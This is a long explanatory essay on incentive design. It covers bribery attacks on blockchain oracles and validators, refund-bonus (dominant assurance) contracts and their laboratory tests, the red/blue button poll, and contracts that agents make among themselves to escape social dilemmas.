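A single sponsor pays nothing because his side wins. When two sponsors oppose each other, one must lose, and because the vote is close, he pays nearly the maximum. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* compares this to a legal battle in which the loser pays the other side's fees. The post argues that in most bets on a disputed fact, someone stands to lose as much as the attacker stands to gain, so an attacker should expect a rival.

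The obvious response to a rival's promise is to outbid it. The post suggests that each voter will choose the side offering the higher bribe, H, with probability H/(L + H), where L is the lower bribe. If the attacker raises his promise to 30 while the defender stays at 11, each player would defect with probability 30/41, or about 73%. The attack would then almost certainly succeed, so every player would do better by cooperating and collecting the defender's 11.

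The bribes determine each side's chance of winning. In equilibrium each player defects with a probability of about 0.58, which is enough for the attack to succeed about 94% of the time. The defender pays about 450 if the attack succeeds, and the attacker pays about 1,420 if it fails. The attacker expects to gain 93 and pay about 82, so outbidding is slightly profitable if the defender doesn't respond.

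But the defender now faces a very likely loss of 450, so he has a strong reason to raise his own promise. A sponsor whose money is locked in escrow can't withdraw when someone outbids him, but if he could, nobody would have believed his promise. According to the post, attackers are safest when they know they have far more capital than any rival, and a voting system is more secure when they are unsure of this. The post also predicts that the attacker will start at a disadvantage, because some voters will be honest regardless and others will never hear about the bribes.

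A reply to the post cites a real example, the takeover fight in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, where one side made shareholders an offer resembling a P + epsilon attack and the other side responded with a similar offer. The reply also describes a defence that doesn't require a rich defender. If voters can appeal and the winning side divides a fixed total, some voters will find it worthwhile to force an appeal in the hope that the attacker can't cover the bribes in the next round.

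A rival's threat to retaliate doesn't always deter an attack. Newman discusses a model by Daniel Moroz and colleagues in which the threat of a counterattack deters someone from reversing a large Bitcoin payment. But an attacker who has bet on a fall in the price of bitcoin profits as soon as the attack becomes known. A counterattack would recover the victim's coins but not their lost value, so the victim has little reason to launch one.

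### Bribing the validators of a blockchain

Many newer blockchains use proof of stake, in which validators approve blocks and have influence in proportion to the coins they hold. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) analyses bribes for "double signing", or approving two conflicting blocks. If validators with at least a third of the stake take part, the attack succeeds and the price of the currency falls.

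They compare bribes that the attacker pays for the act itself, whatever the result, with bribes that he pays only if the attack succeeds. The P + epsilon promise makes a third type:

| When the bribe is due | Is "all honest" still an equilibrium? | Does the attacker pay if everyone joins? |
|---|---|---|
| For the act, whatever the result | No | Yes |
| Only if the attack succeeds | Yes | Yes |
| Only if the attack fails | No | No |

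The first two rows assume that no validator can carry out the attack alone. If the bribe is paid for the act itself, a validator who expects everyone else to be honest can take it, keep her normal rewards and do no harm, so any positive bribe tempts her. If the bribe depends on success, the same validator expects to receive nothing and has no reason to join. "All bribed" is an equilibrium in both cases, provided that no single validator can stop the attack.

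Bribes for the act also allow equilibria in which some validators accept but the attack fails. Those who accept hold just under a third of the stake. The others refuse because each of them is pivotal, as in the 50/49 equilibria of the 99-player game, and would lose more from a successful attack than the bribe is worth.

Karakostas and colleagues then add a penalty. In slashing, validators lock up deposits and lose them if anyone can prove that they misbehaved. In dilution, proven offenders receive no newly issued coins. "All honest" becomes an equilibrium again if every validator would forfeit at least as much as her bribe.

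The deposit is a weaker deterrent than it appears because it is in the currency under attack. Suppose a validator's deposit is worth $100 now and would be worth $20 after a successful attack. If everyone else is honest, she won't take a $50 bribe, because she would lose $100. If everyone else has taken the bribe, though, she would be refusing $50 to save $20. The more an attack reduces the currency's value, the less the attack costs to sustain, and if the currency becomes worthless, the penalty has no effect.

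In January 2024, Ethereum's validators had deposits worth $64.6 billion. Karakostas and colleagues calculate that if an attacker has less than a third of that ($21.5 billion), there is an equilibrium in which too few validators accept bribes for the attack to succeed. For Polkadot, a smaller blockchain, the figure was about $30 million. Newman also considers Ethereum relatively safe because of slashing. But slashing requires proof of an offence, and as Buterin notes, a SchellingCoin program can't distinguish a majority that took bribes from one that told the truth.

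Slashing also doesn't punish some harmful acts. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built three Ethereum contracts that pay for such acts. A validator submits a cryptographic proof that she has done what the briber wanted, and the contract checks it and releases the money. In their July 2025 tests, the fees were about $5 to $8 for setting up a contract and less than $2 for claiming a bribe.

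One contract buys votes to remove a recent block from the chain. The total bribe is less than 0.09 ether, about $334, because it only has to exceed the tiny rewards that validators earn for those votes. But the attack works only if the briber is next in line to propose two blocks in a row and many validators are willing to sell. By the paper's formula, a briber with 10% of the stake needs validators holding about 48% of the remaining stake to accept.

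Another contract pays validators to leave. This increases the briber's share of the stake, and a share of one third could be enough to stop Ethereum from finalising transactions. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimate that the largest holder, with 23.9%, could reach 33% by paying 9.23 ether, about $34,000 at July 2025 prices, to each of 317,982 validators. They call the price per validator accessible to a motivated attacker, but the total would be about 2.9 million ether, or more than $10 billion. (The paper gives 123,611 active validators, which must be a misprint, since the other figures imply about 1.15 million.) The bribe replaces years of lost income, and a validator who leaves gets her deposit back. She could take the bribe and then rejoin under a new address, unless the briber spreads the payment over time.

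These contracts make the briber's promise credible, but they pay for the act, so the briber has to spend the money. Removing a block is cheap because each vote earns so little, and it would be cheap even without a conditional promise.

### Evidence from working oracles

A pilot by Kleros provided the most direct test of the P + epsilon attack on an oracle, a system that reports outside facts to programs on a blockchain. As Kleros' *Doges on Trial* explains, users submitted images for a list of pictures of the "doge" dog meme, challenged entries they thought invalid, and served as jurors in the disputes. The attackers wanted jurors to accept pictures of cats.

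Ordinary bribes, in which an attacker promised jurors part of his winnings, bought few votes. Attackers also set up P + epsilon contracts in seven disputes. In the rounds where these contracts guaranteed a bribe, 33 of 163 votes, or about 20%, went the attacker's way. The largest test was the final round of one dispute, which could not be appealed. The attacker lost with 24 of 122 votes and owed money for all 24. In another dispute, the attacker won the first two rounds but lost the third 14 to 0, on appeal, when no bribe was on offer.

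If every juror had cared only about money and understood the offer, nearly all the votes should have gone to the attacker. Kleros suggests several reasons they didn't. The jurors were mostly enthusiasts who wanted the project to succeed, the offer was hard to understand, and some jurors may have distrusted the contract. Several jurors said the bribes were too small.

The pool of jurors was small, with only 49 addresses in the whole pilot. Of the ten jurors who voted more than once in cases involving these bribes, eight always voted the same way. There is also little sign that the guarantee itself persuaded anyone. In the largest case, 30 of 99 votes went the attacker's way in the three rounds before the final one, when the contract existed but jurors couldn't be sure it would pay them. That is a higher proportion than in the final round, although with so few jurors the difference may be due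 to chance.

Kleros's appeals also make large attacks expensive. If all but one of M jurors in a round take the bribe and the attacker later loses on appeal, the lone dissenter collects the deposits of the other M − 1. To outweigh that prize, the attacker must promise each juror more than M − 1 deposits, so his total exposure grows roughly with the square of M. It is at least 90 deposits for 10 jurors and at least 9,900 for 100. An attacker can avoid this by limiting bribes to whichever round turns out to be the last, but then a juror who expects the attacker to lose on appeal has no reason to accept.

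UMA, the oracle that settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket, handles far more money. Its token holders vote in proportion to their holdings, and those in the minority pay a penalty. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* carries a Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of these votes, which found that the ten largest wallets accounted for more than half the votes in most disputes. In nearly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation.

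None of this is evidence of a P + epsilon attack, and UMA is poorly suited to one. A holder with a large share of the votes is often pivotal, and the basic promise pays a pivotal voter nothing for tipping the result. Such a holder may not need a sponsor, because she can bet on the result and profit if her side wins. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that in March 2025 a single actor used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way.

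The same article describes a dispute in which knowing the truth did little to help voters predict how others would vote. Traders had bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. It sold 32 bitcoin before the deadline but announced the sale on June 1. Some argued that the sale counted because of when it took place, and others that it didn't because nobody had confirmed it in time. A voter who wanted to avoid the penalty had to guess which interpretation the largest holders would prefer.

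## Refund bonuses that reward people for pledging

Fundraisers can make much the same promise as Miller's attacker, by offering to pay people who pledged money if the campaign fails.

The philosopher David Hume thought a thousand people could never agree on a shared project, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others. He concluded that governments have to build the bridges and harbours. In *Making Markets Work Better*, Tabarrok (2017) quotes the passage and replies that private organisers could provide many such goods with a contract he designed in the 1990s.

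### From a money-back guarantee to a bonus

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) starts with a town that needs a river dike. A resident who works on it when too few others do wastes effort worth 100. If the others build it, she gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. She does better at home in both cases, as in any prisoner's dilemma.

An assurance contract removes the fear of wasting money on a project that too few others support. The organiser keeps the pledges only if they reach a target and otherwise refunds them, as Kickstarter does. Free-riding remains a problem unless the organiser also requires everyone to take part.

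Suppose a project is worth $100 to each of ten people and costs $800. The organiser asks each of them for $80 and goes ahead only if all ten pledge. Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* adds a refund bonus, here $5, for everyone who pledged to a campaign that fails:

| Others who pledge | Don't pledge | Pledge, money back only | Pledge, money back plus $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
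| 9 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With only the money-back guarantee, pledging is weakly dominant, but a person who expects two others to hold back has no reason to pledge. Any outcome in which at least two people hold back is an equilibrium, because none of them can rescue the campaign alone. There are 1,013 such equilibria and one in which the project goes ahead. If pledging takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, the only equilibria without randomising are "all pledge" and "nobody pledges", and people who fear the campaign will fail may hold back and so cause it to fail.

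With the bonus, pledging gives a person 20 instead of 0 if the other nine all pledge, and 5 instead of 0 if they don't, so pledging is strictly dominant. All ten people pledge and the organiser pays no bonuses. This agrees with Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem, since "all pledge" was already a strict equilibrium. The bonus can be tiny, as long as it outweighs the trouble of pledging. The organiser would owe at most $45, if nine people pledged and one didn't.

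Tabarrok compares the bonus to deposit insurance, which stops bank runs by promising to pay out if one happens. He assumes that pledgers can enforce the contract and that the organiser will pay for the same reason a lottery pays its winners.

### When the project doesn't need everyone

Requiring all ten pledges prevents free-riding, but it also gives every person a veto. If each person has a 1% chance of failing to pledge for some unrelated reason, a campaign that needs every pledge succeeds about 90% of the time with ten people, 37% with 100, and almost never with 1,000. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem* would not want the Earth's survival to depend on such a contract, because somebody would be sure to refuse.

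The organiser might therefore settle for nine pledges of $90:

| Others who pledge | Don't pledge | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 100 | 10 |

When nine others have pledged, a person can get the project for free by not pledging, so pledging is no longer dominant. But if nobody randomises, exactly nine people pledge in every equilibrium, and the project still goes ahead. With fewer than nine pledges, anyone who hasn't pledged would gain by doing so, either from the bonus or from the project itself.

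If the organiser requires only eight pledges, he must ask for $100 each, which is all the project is worth to anyone. Once eight others have pledged, a person gains $100 by holding back and nothing by pledging. When only seven others have pledged, her pledge would secure the project but leave her no better off. Stopping at seven pledges is therefore also an equilibrium, and the organiser then owes $35 in bonuses. Tabarrok rules this out by keeping the price below what the project is worth to each person.

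He defends the result by pointing out that anyone who expects the campaign to fail wants to pledge and collect the bonus, so pessimism no longer keeps people from pledging. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, he said that everyone signs up for the bonus until somebody pushes the campaign over its threshold. If the organiser can keep non-payers out, as with a toll bridge, pledging is a dominant strategy however few pledges the campaign needs.

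Buterin was not persuaded. In his reply to DanielVarga, his main argument against both kinds of assurance contract was that exact splits are fragile in large groups. An equilibrium with exactly nine pledgers requires ten people to agree on which of them will get the project free, and each of them would like to be that person.

If the ten people can't settle who will free-ride, and all pledge with the same probability, that probability is about 0.74 in the only equilibrium. The campaign then reaches nine pledges 21% of the time, and the organiser pays an average of about $27 in bonuses. With 100 people, 90 pledges needed and the same price and bonus, the success rate falls to about 9%. In the group of ten, raising the bonus to $50 lifts the success rate to about 57%, but the organiser then pays about $160 on average. The size of the bonus therefore matters a great deal when some people can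 free-ride, although one cent is enough when every pledge is necessary.

Tabarrok mentions that such a randomised equilibrium exists but sets it aside, because his profit-seeking organiser would require all ten pledges at just under $100 each. That answers the objection only if the organiser knows how much each person values the project.

Tabarrok also analyses a version in which he doesn't. Each person privately values the project at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let K be the number of pledges required and V* the lowest value at which a person will pledge. The organiser's expected revenue, after paying any bonuses, is

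V* × K × (the probability that exactly K people pledge).

All of his net revenue therefore comes from when every pledge is decisive. If the project costs nothing to produce and the group is large, his most profitable campaign requires pledges from about half the people and fails about half the time.

For 100 people, the project is worth about 50 in total, but the organiser expects to raise only about 2. Under the formula, the organiser's profit is proportional to the square root of the group's size, not to the size itself as Tabarrok concludes, because the chance of hitting K exactly shrinks as the group grows. With 10,000 people, the organiser expects to raise about 20 for something worth 5,000. This supports Buterin's objection, at least for organisers who need to make a profit.

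Success is more likely when people value the project similarly. In another of Tabarrok's examples, values cluster around 0.5 and the best contract requires all 100 people to pledge. The chance that they all do is about 90%. Tabarrok puts the contract's chance of success at over 99%, but that is the chance that any one person pledges.

### Campaigns in the laboratory

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports an experiment in which groups of ten students took part in two-minute campaigns. Each student privately learned what a project was worth to her, from 20 to 100 experimental dollars. The target was 300, about half the project's average total value. Students could pledge any amount, as often as they liked, and watch the total rise, but they couldn't withdraw a pledge. Two projects always competed for their money.

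Some campaigns offered no bonus. Others offered 20% of whatever a student had pledged, either at any time or only in the first minute:

| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns funded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall when a campaign failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonuses paid per campaign | none | 21.4 | 12.8 |

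Both bonuses significantly increased the success rate, but the difference between them was not significant. The bonuses also reduced free-riding. In failed campaigns without a bonus, 22% of students pledged nothing, compared with about 8% when there was one.

No student in this experiment had a dominant strategy, because students chose their own amounts and each could hope that somebody else would make up the difference. In theory, the bonus removes the equilibria in which a campaign never gets started, and the smaller shortfalls suggest that it did so here, although it didn't determine who would contribute the last few dollars.

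Cason and colleagues recorded when each campaign first reached the point where a single student would gain by pledging the remaining amount herself. Without a bonus, only 65% of campaigns reached that point. With a bonus available throughout, 94% did, but typically with ten seconds left, and many failed in the final rush. Limiting the bonus to the first minute brought the typical time forward to 58 seconds into the campaign, which left students another minute to pledge the rest.

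The same laboratory tried five other designs, including flat bonuses of 3 or 6 for anyone who pledged at least 30. Their success rates ranged from 48% to 63%. In the three main treatments, success became less common over successive rounds as students learned to wait.

Li, Liu and Swallow (2021), in *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*, gave groups a harder task, with the bobolink in mind, a bird that nests in hayfields in the northeastern United States. Farmers will delay their harvest to protect the nests if someone covers their losses, but protecting only part of a field doesn't help, and there are many fields to protect.

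In the experiment, groups of five to seven students could fund up to six units of a shared good. Each unit cost 10 per head. The first was worth an average of 20 to each student and the sixth 10. Everyone offered an amount for each unit, and the group received units in order until the offers for one fell short of its cost. In some treatments, students who had offered at least a set amount for that unit received the set amount as compensation.

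With a payment of 14 attached to the first three units, groups funded the first unit 95% of the time, compared with 80% without a payment. The rates were 77% and 53% for the second unit, and 45% and 13% for the third. A payment of 10 did not significantly change how often groups funded the first two units. Li, Liu and Swallow suggest that the payment works partly by giving people a target for their offers, and that 10 was too low a target for students who could have offered more.

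These payments are far larger than Tabarrok's token bonus, since 14 is more than each student's share of the cost. They also came due often, because groups failed to fund the third unit 55% of the time. Each failure made the provider liable to anyone who had offered 14 or more for the first unit the group missed. In a treatment that covered all six units, the provider was liable in every round because no group ever funded the sixth.

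The evidence isn't all favourable. Li, Liu and Swallow note that a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas, in which everyone contributed simultaneously, found no strong general advantage for refund bonuses. The clearest gains in the 2021 study came when participants could see the total and respond to it. Exact coordination is much easier under those conditions than in the large, confused groups Buterin had in mind, so the laboratory results don't settle his objection.

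Tabarrok is more confident. In August 2026 he announced a guide to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, writing that he and his colleagues had tested refund bonuses in the laboratory "and they work!" He presents them as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 argument that no decentralised price system could supply public goods in the right amounts.

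### Who pays when a campaign fails

In theory, the organiser never has to pay a refund bonus, but Tabarrok told the Foresight Institute that bonuses fall due about a third of the time. When they do, the organiser has no project revenue to pay them with.

He can recover it by setting his target above his costs. Cason and colleagues calculated what an organiser would have earned on average if each project had cost him less than the 300 he was asking for:

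| Cost of the project | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

With the early bonus, the organiser gets many more projects funded than with no bonus, for about the same return. The return is slightly higher, but the difference is small compared with the margin of error. The unrestricted bonus leaves the organiser worse off than offering none. With either bonus, contributors to successful campaigns pay for the bonuses on failed ones through the higher target. Tabarrok had expected competition between organisers to push the price down to cost, but that would leave no money for the bonuses.

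A benefactor could cover the cost instead. Li, Liu and Swallow compare this to the matching grants that charities already use, except that the benefactor's money is at risk only if the campaign fails. But they found that the provider could make a net gain without a benefactor when there was a medium-sized payment on the more valuable units.

The organiser loses the most when people value the project at less than the price he asks. Suppose it is worth only $60 to each of the ten people, he still asks each for $80, and all ten must pledge. In every equilibrium without randomising, exactly nine people pledge, because the tenth would lose $20 by pledging too. The nine collect $5 each, so the organiser owes the full $45. Cason and colleagues suggest that offering a bonus might therefore signal that an organiser has a good project.

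Panickssery, a blogger, offered to review a book by Steven Pinker if ten people sent him $20 each. If fewer did, he would return $25 to each of them. Nine people sent money, so he lost $45 and didn't have to write the review. He suspected that some of them took part for the novelty.

Bonuses may also attract pledges from people who hope the campaign will fail. If nine people value the project at $100 and the tenth values it at $60, the tenth should still pledge if she thinks there is less than a 20% chance that all the others will. If they all do, she pays $80 for something worth $60 to her. When a Foresight Institute audience member raised this problem, Tabarrok agreed that it needed study and called such people "force riders".

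### Red and blue buttons

In all of these campaigns, pledgers at least get their money back. On April 24, 2026, the writer Tim Urban posted a poll about a threshold game with no refund. Everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than 50% press blue, everyone survives. If less than 50% do, only those who pressed red survive. According to *Sawtooth Problems* (2026), an essay on the poll, 57.9% chose blue, so everyone would have lived.

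Pressing blue is weakly dominated for a player who cares only about her own survival, because red always keeps her alive and blue does so only if enough others press it. Nobody gains by free-riding, since everyone survives when blue wins. "All red" and "all blue" are both equilibria in which everyone lives.

In *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, Soave (2026) argues that blue-pressers put themselves in danger for no reason and then rely on others to rescue them. He adds that with 8 billion people voting, a single vote has almost no chance of deciding the result.

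That last argument works for a selfish voter but not for one who values other people's lives as much as her own. Suppose she thinks the share pressing blue is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Her chance of casting the decisive vote is about 1 in 1.6 billion, but a decisive blue vote would save about 4 billion people. By pressing blue, she saves an average of 2.5 lives and runs a 50% risk of losing her own.

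She also has to consider who else is voting. Pirate Wires' *which button would you press* (2026) reports that Urban included even toddlers among the voters, and some of them would press blue without understanding the danger, so she can't realistically count on everyone pressing red. The article also reports that AI chatbots were divided on the question.

Blue's lead doesn't seem to come from the colours or from Urban's followers. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) surveyed 1,112 American adults. It asked half of them the original question, and 64% chose blue, 19% chose red and the rest were unsure. The other half saw yellow instead of blue and purple instead of red, and 62% chose yellow.

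How the choice is described may matter more. In *Sawtooth Problems*, choosing blue means stepping into a giant blender, which stays off if more than half of people step in. The payoffs are the same as in the original version, but the essay's author, who firmly presses blue there, would stay out of the blender.

Voters also don't seem to respond much to the threshold. When Aella, another popular poster of polls, raised it to 80%, 66.5% still chose blue. This would have killed about two thirds of the participants, whereas the same vote under Urban's rules would have saved everyone.

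People risk nothing by answering a poll, so they may choose blue to look generous. Aella tried a version on her small social network in which users who chose blue would permanently lose their accounts if fewer than half of the others chose it too. Pirate Wires reports that blue won there as well.

Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025) had already tested the game with money in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, after a similar poll in 2023. Groups of seven chose between a circle and a triangle. One shape always paid £1, and the other paid £1 only if at least four people chose it. Over ten rounds, participants chose the risky shape 70% of the time, even though it could never pay more than the safe one, and enough people chose it to meet the threshold in 90% of rounds.

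### Insuring the people who press blue

In the money version, a sponsor can remove the danger of choosing blue. Suppose 99 people play, and blue-pressers each lose L if fewer than 50 people press blue. The sponsor promises each of them slightly more than L in that case:

| Others who press blue | Red | Blue, no promise | Blue, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48 | 0 | -L | Slightly above 0 |
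| 49 to 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus changes blue from a weakly dominated choice to a weakly dominant one. A player who expects blue to lose should press it for the small profit, and one who expects it to win is no worse off pressing it. If all players press blue, the sponsor pays nothing.

There is also an equilibrium in which exactly 49 people press blue, like the campaign stuck at seven pledges. Each of the others could save the sponsor a large sum by pressing blue but would gain nothing herself, so the sponsor owes slightly more than 49 × L. He can eliminate this equilibrium by also promising blue-pressers a token payment if exactly 50 people press blue. He would owe nothing if everyone pressed blue.

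If everyone in the world played with $100 at stake, the sponsor's escrow would have to hold about $400 billion. A higher threshold makes the promise riskier. With 1,000 players, $100 at stake and a threshold of 80%, a vote like the one in Aella's poll would cost the sponsor at least $66,500.

Konovalov and colleagues tried compensating people for half of their loss, by paying £0.50 instead of nothing to those who chose the risky shape when it missed the threshold. Participants chose it 59% of the time, compared with 70% without compensation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The risky shape reached the threshold in only 58% of rounds. With six groups in each treatment, this is weak evidence that partial compensation does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

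The incentives help explain this result. A selfish player still risks £0.50 for no possible gain, so the risky shape remains weakly dominated. A player who wants to protect the others has less reason to choose it, because their losses have also halved. Full compensation would remove that reason entirely, but the small profit would give her a selfish reason to choose the risky shape. None of the treatments offered that profit.

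Such a promise does not work when the loss is death. To make blue weakly dominant, the sponsor would have to leave someone who pressed blue at least as well off when blue falls short as if she had pressed red, but she would be dead and unable to use the money. The sponsor could pay her family instead, but that would persuade only someone who valued the payment to them more than her own life.

The sponsor could also offer the money in advance, as employers do for dangerous work. People who thought blue was very likely to win might accept, but anyone sure that it would lose would refuse any amount. The sponsor would have to pay everyone who accepted, even if blue won.

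## Contracts among the agents themselves

In the prisoner's dilemma, a sponsor who can only hand out money has to pay 2 every time the two players cooperate. The players can get the same result for nothing by agreeing to pay fines for defecting.

### A penalty for defecting

Suppose the two players sign a side contract, an enforceable agreement to transfer payoffs to each other depending on what they do. Under this one, a player who defects while her partner cooperates pays the partner t. Each player then faces these payoffs:

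| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | t |
| **Defect** | 3 − t | 1 |

If t is above 1, cooperating is better in both columns, so it is strictly dominant. Both players cooperate and nobody pays anything. If t is exactly 1, a player is indifferent in both columns.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this contract with t = 1.5 to introduce its work on AI agents that learn by trial and error. In its version of the game, the players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. The contract leaves a lone defector with −1.5, less than the −1 she would have got by cooperating.

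With other payoffs, t must exceed both greed (what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator) and fear (what she loses by cooperating with a defector). Greed and fear both equal 1 in these two games.

The players have to commit before they act. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast their contracts with "gifting", in which agents can give each other rewards without committing beforehand. Gifting can't change a game's equilibria, because a selfish player who already has what she wanted has no reason to give anything away.

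A deposit works in much the same way. Each player puts d in escrow and gets it back only if she cooperates. Defecting now pays 3 − d or 1 − d, compared with 2 or 0 for cooperating, so any deposit above 1 makes cooperation strictly dominant. In Barrett and Dannenberg's five-player prisoner's dilemma, the group would have to deposit slightly more than the 15 a sponsor would have to spend, but players who cooperate get their money back.

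If a forfeited deposit goes to the partner, the payoffs are the same as under the penalty contract, but the partner gains by making a false accusation. An escrow agent who keeps forfeited deposits has the same incentive. Destroying the money removes this incentive but makes mutual defection even worse for the players.

Listing a payment for every combination of actions becomes unmanageable in a long game. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes an alternative in which players take a stake in one another's future rewards. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma gives the other a share s of her earnings. A lone defector then keeps 3(1 − s) and a lone cooperator receives 3s. Once s is above one third, cooperating is strictly dominant, because it yields more than defecting both against a cooperator (2 versus less than 2) and against a defector (more than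 1 versus 1). The players need a reliable record of each other's earnings, but not of each other's actions.

### Getting everyone to sign

The players still have to agree to the contract. If it takes effect only when both sign, a player who signs gets 2 if the other also signs and 1 if not, while a player who refuses gets 1. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, but "nobody signs" is also an equilibrium, as with a money-back guarantee.

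A refund bonus of one cent would remove that equilibrium by making signing strictly dominant. A suitable contract between the players therefore lets a sponsor get cooperation for free, which the sponsor can't do in the prisoner's dilemma itself.

Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose a scheme in which everyone first decides whether to pay a deposit. If everyone pays, each person gets her deposit back when she contributes her share of the public good. If anyone doesn't pay the deposit, those who did get a refund and the group plays the original game. With large enough deposits, it is an equilibrium for everyone to pay and then contribute.

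A three-player example shows why the scheme needs everybody. Each player has 1, which she can keep or contribute. The group multiplies contributions by 1.5 and shares the result equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player:

| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Keep** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Whatever the others do, a player gains 0.5 by keeping the money, so a deposit above 0.5 makes contributing strictly dominant for anyone who has paid one. If the contract binds whoever signs, even when others refuse, then signing amounts to contributing, so the table above also gives the payoffs to signing and staying out. If two players sign, they get 1 each and the holdout gets 2, compared with 1.5 each if all three sign. Staying out is strictly dominant, so the players face the same dilemma when deciding whether to sign.

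Under Gerber and Wichardt's rule, a player who refuses when the other two have signed gets 1 instead of 1.5. But one refusal, for whatever reason, blocks the contract for everyone.

The group might compromise by letting the contract take effect once two players sign. In this example the two signers would get 1 each, the same as with no contract. Suppose instead that the group doubles contributions. Two signers would then get about 1.33 each and the holdout about 2.33, while all three would get 2 each if everyone signed. Two players now have good reason to sign, but each would prefer to be the third, who does better by staying out, as in the threshold public good.

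This also undermines the all-or-nothing rule. If one player refuses, the other two would do better to sign a new contract between themselves than to give up. A player who foresees this can refuse and wait for the others to sign. Unanimity works only if the group commits not to try again with fewer members.

Christoffersen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by letting one agent propose a contract, which any other agent can veto. The contract may include a fee for signing. They prove that if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total payoff. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it doesn't rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

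The proposer also takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player gets 1 without a contract and 2 with one, so the proposer can charge her a fee of 1. The proposer then ends up with 3, while she gets 1, the same as if both had defected. Christoffersen and colleagues note that this hardly matters for a fleet of robots with one owner but is unfair in other settings. Taking turns to propose isn't a simple fix, because an agent may use its own contract to strengthen its position for when another agent proposes, and the result can be inefficient.

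### When each player makes her own offers

Economists often assume that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement, an idea associated with Ronald Coase. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, test it by letting every player announce, independently and at the same time, what she will pay the others for each combination of actions. The offers are public and binding. Everyone knows all the payoffs, and making an offer costs nothing.

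Their main example is a public good for two people. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth another 3:

| | Other contributes | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2 | −1 |
| **Don't contribute** | 4 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The players seem able to solve it by each promising to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then weakly dominant. If the other player contributes, a player gets 2 whether or not she contributes herself. If the other player doesn't, she gets 1 by contributing and 0 otherwise.

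But neither player wants to make her half of this pair of offers. Suppose player 2 has offered 2 for player 1's contribution. Player 1 can reply by promising player 2 slightly more than 1 for every contribution that *either* of them makes. Player 1 then has no reason to contribute, because she would have to pay for her own contribution. Player 2 can see this but still contributes, because the payment just covers his loss. Player 1 gets almost 3 instead of 2.

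The general argument has four steps:

1. Suppose only player 1 could make offers. She would pay player 2 slightly more than 1 to contribute and would not contribute herself, which would give her almost 4 − 1 = 3. Jackson and Wilkie call this limit of 3 her solo payoff.
2. Player 2's offers can't deprive her of it. She can promise to return whatever he offers her in each outcome, and add the offer from step 1 on top.
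3. If the players don't randomise over their offers, each of them must therefore get at least 3 in equilibrium, or 6 between them.
4. The most they can get between them is 4, when both contribute. No such equilibrium exists, and the equilibria in which they do randomise are inefficient.

Jackson and Wilkie show that cooperation is possible with offers in some prisoner's dilemmas. In one, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Here too a player can pay her partner 1 to cooperate while she defects, but that leaves her with 3, the same as she gets from mutual cooperation, so she has no reason to.

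More generally, efficient cooperation is impossible under these rules whenever greed exceeds fear, because a player then gains more by exploiting her partner than she must pay him to accept it. In the public good example, greed is 2 and fear is 1. In the standard prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both are 1, so efficient cooperation is possible, but it would not be if a lone defector got 3.1 instead of 3.

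Offers between players can help in a coordination game. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Either player can make the same kind of promise as a sponsor, offering to pay the other 2 if he chooses A and she chooses B. A is then dominant for him, so both choose A and no money changes hands. Jackson and Wilkie prove that only the better equilibrium survives in this game. They also give a game with three actions per player in which offers destroy an efficient equilibrium, because each player can pay for an outcome that suits her better.

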